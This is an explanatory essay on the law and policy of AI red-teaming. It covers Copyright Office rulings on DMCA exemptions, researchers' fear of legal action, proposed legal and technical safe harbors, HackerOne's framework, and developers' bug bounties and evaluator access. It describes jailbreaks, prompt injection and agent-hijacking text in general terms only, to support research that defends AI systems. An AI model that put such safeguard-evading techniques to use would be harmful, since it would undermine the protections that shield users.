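While HackerOne was writing to the Justice Department, it was also seeking protection under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, generally forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a program to look for flaws may therefore violate Section 1201 even if she never pirates the program.

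Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law and created a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that supporters of an exemption must provide evidence that the ban is hindering, or is likely to hinder, lawful uses of a class of works. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including the renewal of the one for good-faith security research.

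Jonathan Weiss petitioned in that round for a new exemption covering research on generative AI. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, it would have allowed researchers to circumvent technical protections to test AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar faults. Senator Mark Warner supported the idea, calling research into bias and other harmful outputs "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" in a letter quoted in Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*.

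The Justice Department also supported a copyright exemption under Section 1201 for people who test generative AI for bias, according to HackerOne's letter. The letter cites an April 15, 2024 comment from John Lynch, chief of the computer-crime section that prosecutors must consult on CFAA charges. The department's own charging policy did not clearly cover such testing.

Panelists at the U.S. Copyright Office's online hearing on April 17 included Michael Ayers of AACS LA, which licenses the encryption used on Blu-ray discs, and Ilona Cohen (*Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). Companies that depend on such encryption have an interest in keeping exemptions narrow, since a tool that breaks the encryption for research can also break it for copying.

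The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA supported an AI exemption modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

In October 2024, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. According to HackerOne, she found too little evidence that Section 1201 was significantly deterring researchers from testing AI models. Law360 quotes another reason, that the problems researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from Section 1201. For example, a copyright exemption would not oblige a provider to reopen a researcher's account after closing it.

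Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. The statute limited what her office could consider, and the office stressed that its refusals in that round were not judgments on the merits of the activities.

Supporters welcomed some of the Copyright Office's reasoning about particular techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that, in the Office's view, a researcher does not violate Section 1201 merely by using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails, or by creating new accounts to get back into a system after a test. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked the Office to clarify this.

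The view on prompts makes sense because a jailbreak changes what the model writes but does not unlock the underlying program or let the user copy it. Someone who opens a new account likewise goes through normal registration and breaks no encryption. If these methods circumvent nothing, the people who use them do not need an exemption, so a refusal to grant one could also be a partial win for them.

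This win was limited, however, because the Register's recommendation is not a court ruling, and a company suing under Section 1201 could ask a judge to disagree with it. The reasoning also does not apply to the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after her provider tells her in writing to stay away may be safe under Section 1201, but the Justice Department would consider her access unauthorized, and so might a court that followed the Ninth Circuit's Facebook decision.

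The refusal still matters for tests that break a digital lock, such as decrypting the software on a device to examine the model inside it. The existing exemption may cover a researcher who does this to find a security flaw, but there is no equivalent for one who does it to measure bias, so the distinction between security and trustworthiness matters under copyright law too.

Supporters can try again in the current rulemaking, which will set the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The existing exemption for security research will probably be renewed. It is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption on that list except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew opposition and will get a full review.

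AI trustworthiness research has no exemption to renew, so supporters would have to propose a new one. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted them into ten classes. The overview in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* does not list all ten, so it is unclear from the overview whether AI research is among them. Supporters of the proposed exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027 to respond. Anyone who proposes an AI exemption will again have to show that Section 1201, rather than a provider's control over its accounts, is stopping the research.

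## Fear of legal action and the safe harbors proposed for AI researchers

The best evidence that legal risk holds research back comes from interviews with security researchers. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk over their work, and eight lawyers and other professionals who had helped such people. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy project disclose.io.

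Some of the researchers had abandoned projects, withdrawn conference talks or left a field. Others had found flaws and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three said buyers had offered them "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that contract law was by far the most frequently mentioned legal risk, because testing a product often means breaking its terms of service. The CFAA came second, followed by the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud is a worry for researchers who use invented identities, for instance to see how a platform treats different kinds of people. Xiao, Sellars and colleagues (2025) discuss that risk in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. They consider the older risks, including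 the CFAA, better understood than they used to be and in some respects much reduced.

Interviewees found legal threats disruptive and expensive even when the company never followed through. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back down. If so, researchers without access to a lawyer probably suffer most.

Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal risk, so their study is good evidence of the fear's effects but not of how common it is. It also covers computer research in general, and there is less evidence on AI research.

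### Evidence from AI research

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited common tests such as jailbreaks. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if the tester reported the results. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

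Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they describe what happened to Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Southen tested Midjourney's image generator and concluded that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms for anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Someone who prompts for copyrighted characters to see whether they appear could reasonably wonder if that clause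 applies to them.

The paper's evidence of a chilling effect comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers used milder attacks than they wanted to, or shared their findings only with friends. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it excludes anyone deterred from doing the research at all. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that less well-connected researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

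Academics often publish jailbreaks, which is a reason to doubt that fear of legal action deters research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, answer that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much research has been deterred.

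Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI company suing a good-faith tester or having one prosecuted, and none appears to have come to light since. Their closest example is OpenAI's hacking accusation against the New York Times, which OpenAI made as a defendant. But a private threat that made a researcher give up would leave no public trace.

AI researchers fear legal action under the CFAA because the law is unsettled and because of what has happened to researchers in other fields. They also fear losing their accounts, because at least four AI companies have issued suspensions. A suspension can halt unrelated projects that depend on the same account, and returning after a ban raises the same issue of unauthorized access as Facebook's case against Power Ventures.

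### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two voluntary promises, one for each fear.

The first is a legal safe harbor. The company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules on how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. It declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA, gives up any claim under Section 1201 and waives the terms of service that would forbid the tests. If someone else takes the researcher to court, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

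In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has listed. She promptly reports what she finds and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She avoids disrupting the service or harming its users. If a test exposes other people's data, she stops, reports the exposure and deletes her copies.

The proposed safe harbor would cover tests for any behavior that an AI company's usage policy prohibits, so it would be much broader than the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy. A researcher measuring racial bias would no longer have to argue that bias is a security flaw.

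The most important condition for Longpre and colleagues is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. A company with that power could decide that a researcher who published an embarrassing paper had acted in bad faith. The proposed legal safe harbor would be open to anyone, and good faith would depend on whether the researcher had followed the rules. If she and the company disagreed, she would have to justify her conduct to a court afterwards.

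The second promise is a technical safe harbor. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would restore any it wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. This promise is harder to keep because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's.

One solution is to have outside organizations vet researchers in advance. Longpre and colleagues suggest universities, nonprofits and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. Each organization would approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse of its access keys. Meta had already given researchers access to social media data in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues recognize that the plan would achieve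 little if companies accepted only a few partners.

The alternative is an independent review after a suspension. The paper's appendix sketches a version in which researchers register their projects beforehand. Suppose a graduate student registers a three-month study of whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, giving her name, university, access key, topic and dates. In the second month, the company's software flags her account. The company finds her form and checks whether it recognizes her institution, whether her prompts fit the topic and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. Questions about weapons would fit her registered topic, but requests for a thousand phishing emails would not. If the company still had concerns, it could suspend her account and send its reasons to her university. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline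 of perhaps 30 days.

This would work well for a graduate student but badly for Southen, whose name appears on the paper without an institution. He would probably fail the first check, even though his is the only case the paper describes in any detail.

### Would safe harbors help malicious users?

Companies have reason to worry that criminals will pose as researchers or copy the jailbreaks that real researchers publish. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person does. Someone who breaks the law, harms users or publishes a flaw without reporting it first does not meet the conditions, so the company can still act against them. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway, and that without outside testing nobody else would know the flaws existed.

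This is a good answer, at least for the legal safe harbor. Fraudsters would lose its protection by committing fraud, and the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service was probably not what deterred them.

The argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbor. Suspending an account stops a harmful project immediately, whereas a review of good faith comes later. A person who has already extracted dangerous instructions keeps them even if the reviewer finds bad faith. Registration reduces this risk, but only by bringing back some of the vetting that the proposal was meant to loosen.

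Klyman and colleagues also go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". A 90-day delay gives a company time to repair its own model, but some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Longpre noted in his talk that researchers who find one often don't know whom to tell. A developer also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The original paper was more cautious and called for more empirical work on these trade-offs.

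### The open letter and HackerOne's framework

After reading a draft of the proposal in January 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it left some doubt about what these phrases covered. The paper then came out on March 5 with an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, calling for both safe harbors.

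By June, Klyman and colleagues were asking Congress to step in. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government made them. The proposal had two main parts. Congress would expand a Defense Department bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, to cover unsafe behavior by AI models as well as security holes. It would also add generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that few companies actively protected outside research.

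After failing to get a broader charging policy from the Justice Department, HackerOne wrote a promise that companies could adopt themselves. It launched this Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also waives its terms of service to a limited extent and offers to vouch for researchers if someone else sues them.

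HackerOne's statement covers research into any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and it omits the Justice Department's requirement that the researcher be looking "solely" for security flaws. A team could test for data leaks and racial bias in the same session. But the results must still primarily serve the security or safety of the AI system or the people who use it. A strict reading could exclude a study of bias in a hiring tool, because the people harmed are applicants rather than users, though HackerOne presumably did not intend this.

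In its guidance to customers, HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. It adds that a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. The statement does not include a technical safe harbor. By waiving its terms, a company gives up the usual excuse for a ban, but it does not promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals.

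Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that opt in can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and its announcement listed Anthropic and the Defense Department only as customers.

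### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

The leading developers want to hear about jailbreaks, but their public programs promise little to the people who find them.

Under its bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic treats jailbreaks as out of scope and asks people to report them by email instead. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the policy in good faith, but it still judges good faith in its "sole determination", as it did when Longpre and colleagues objected two years earlier. Because the program excludes jailbreaks, it is also unclear whether the promise covers them. Researchers must not reveal a vulnerability until Anthropic gives written permission, and the policy itself sets no deadline for an answer. The AI safe harbor field in HackerOne's record of the policy was blank, although this does not prove that Anthropic turned the safe harbor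 down.

Anthropic is more welcoming to people who find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer many harmful questions. It has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and it has run a bounty for defeating safeguards it had not yet released.

OpenAI's public programs also exclude jailbreaks. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers some AI-specific problems, such as hidden text that hijacks another user's agent at least half the time. It also accepts ways of evading account bans. Jailbreak testing takes place in private campaigns. For the one on biological risks, OpenAI selects participants from applicants and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's general page on disclosure contains no promise about legal action and refers researchers to the bug bounty rules.

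Google had a bug bounty in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found no safe harbor there for AI safety research, no researcher access program and no way to appeal a suspension. Google may have changed its terms since then.

### Access for chosen evaluators

While public protection has grown slowly, developers have given a few organizations far more access than an ordinary account provides. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

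Newer arrangements leave evaluators freer to publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

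These evaluators hardly need a safe harbor, because the developer has invited them. They can also study things that no jailbreak from outside would reveal. A safe harbor does not provide that access, but it protects researchers whom a developer would not invite and who may ask unwelcome questions. Midjourney, for example, would be unlikely to hire Southen to look for plagiarism. Longpre and colleagues feared that selective access would favor researchers who share a company's values, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A right to publish without the developer's approval reduces that pressure but does not remove it.

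### What a company cannot promise

Even a broad safe harbor protects a researcher only from the company that offers it. The company can give up its own right to sue, but its promise does not prevent the government from bringing criminal charges.

The promise could still make a CFAA charge much harder to bring, because the crime requires access without authorization and the provider has declared research on its own systems authorized. But it does not help with crimes that don't depend on the provider's permission. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately generating certain content, particularly images and video, can be illegal in some places even when the purpose is red-teaming. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual pictures of children could be committing a crime even if the company approved the test.

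A company's safe harbor does not waive the rights of other companies or individuals. Suppose a retailer builds a shopping assistant on another developer's model and adopts HackerOne's framework. The retailer can authorize tests of its own system, but the developer has made no such promise and could still object to jailbreaks of its model. So could a customer whose records leak during a test, or an artist whose work the model reproduces. HackerOne acknowledges in its statement that third parties "are not bound". Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to protect responsible red-teaming as well. A policy like the Justice Department's would be one way, but they think a guarantee against criminal liability may require a statute.
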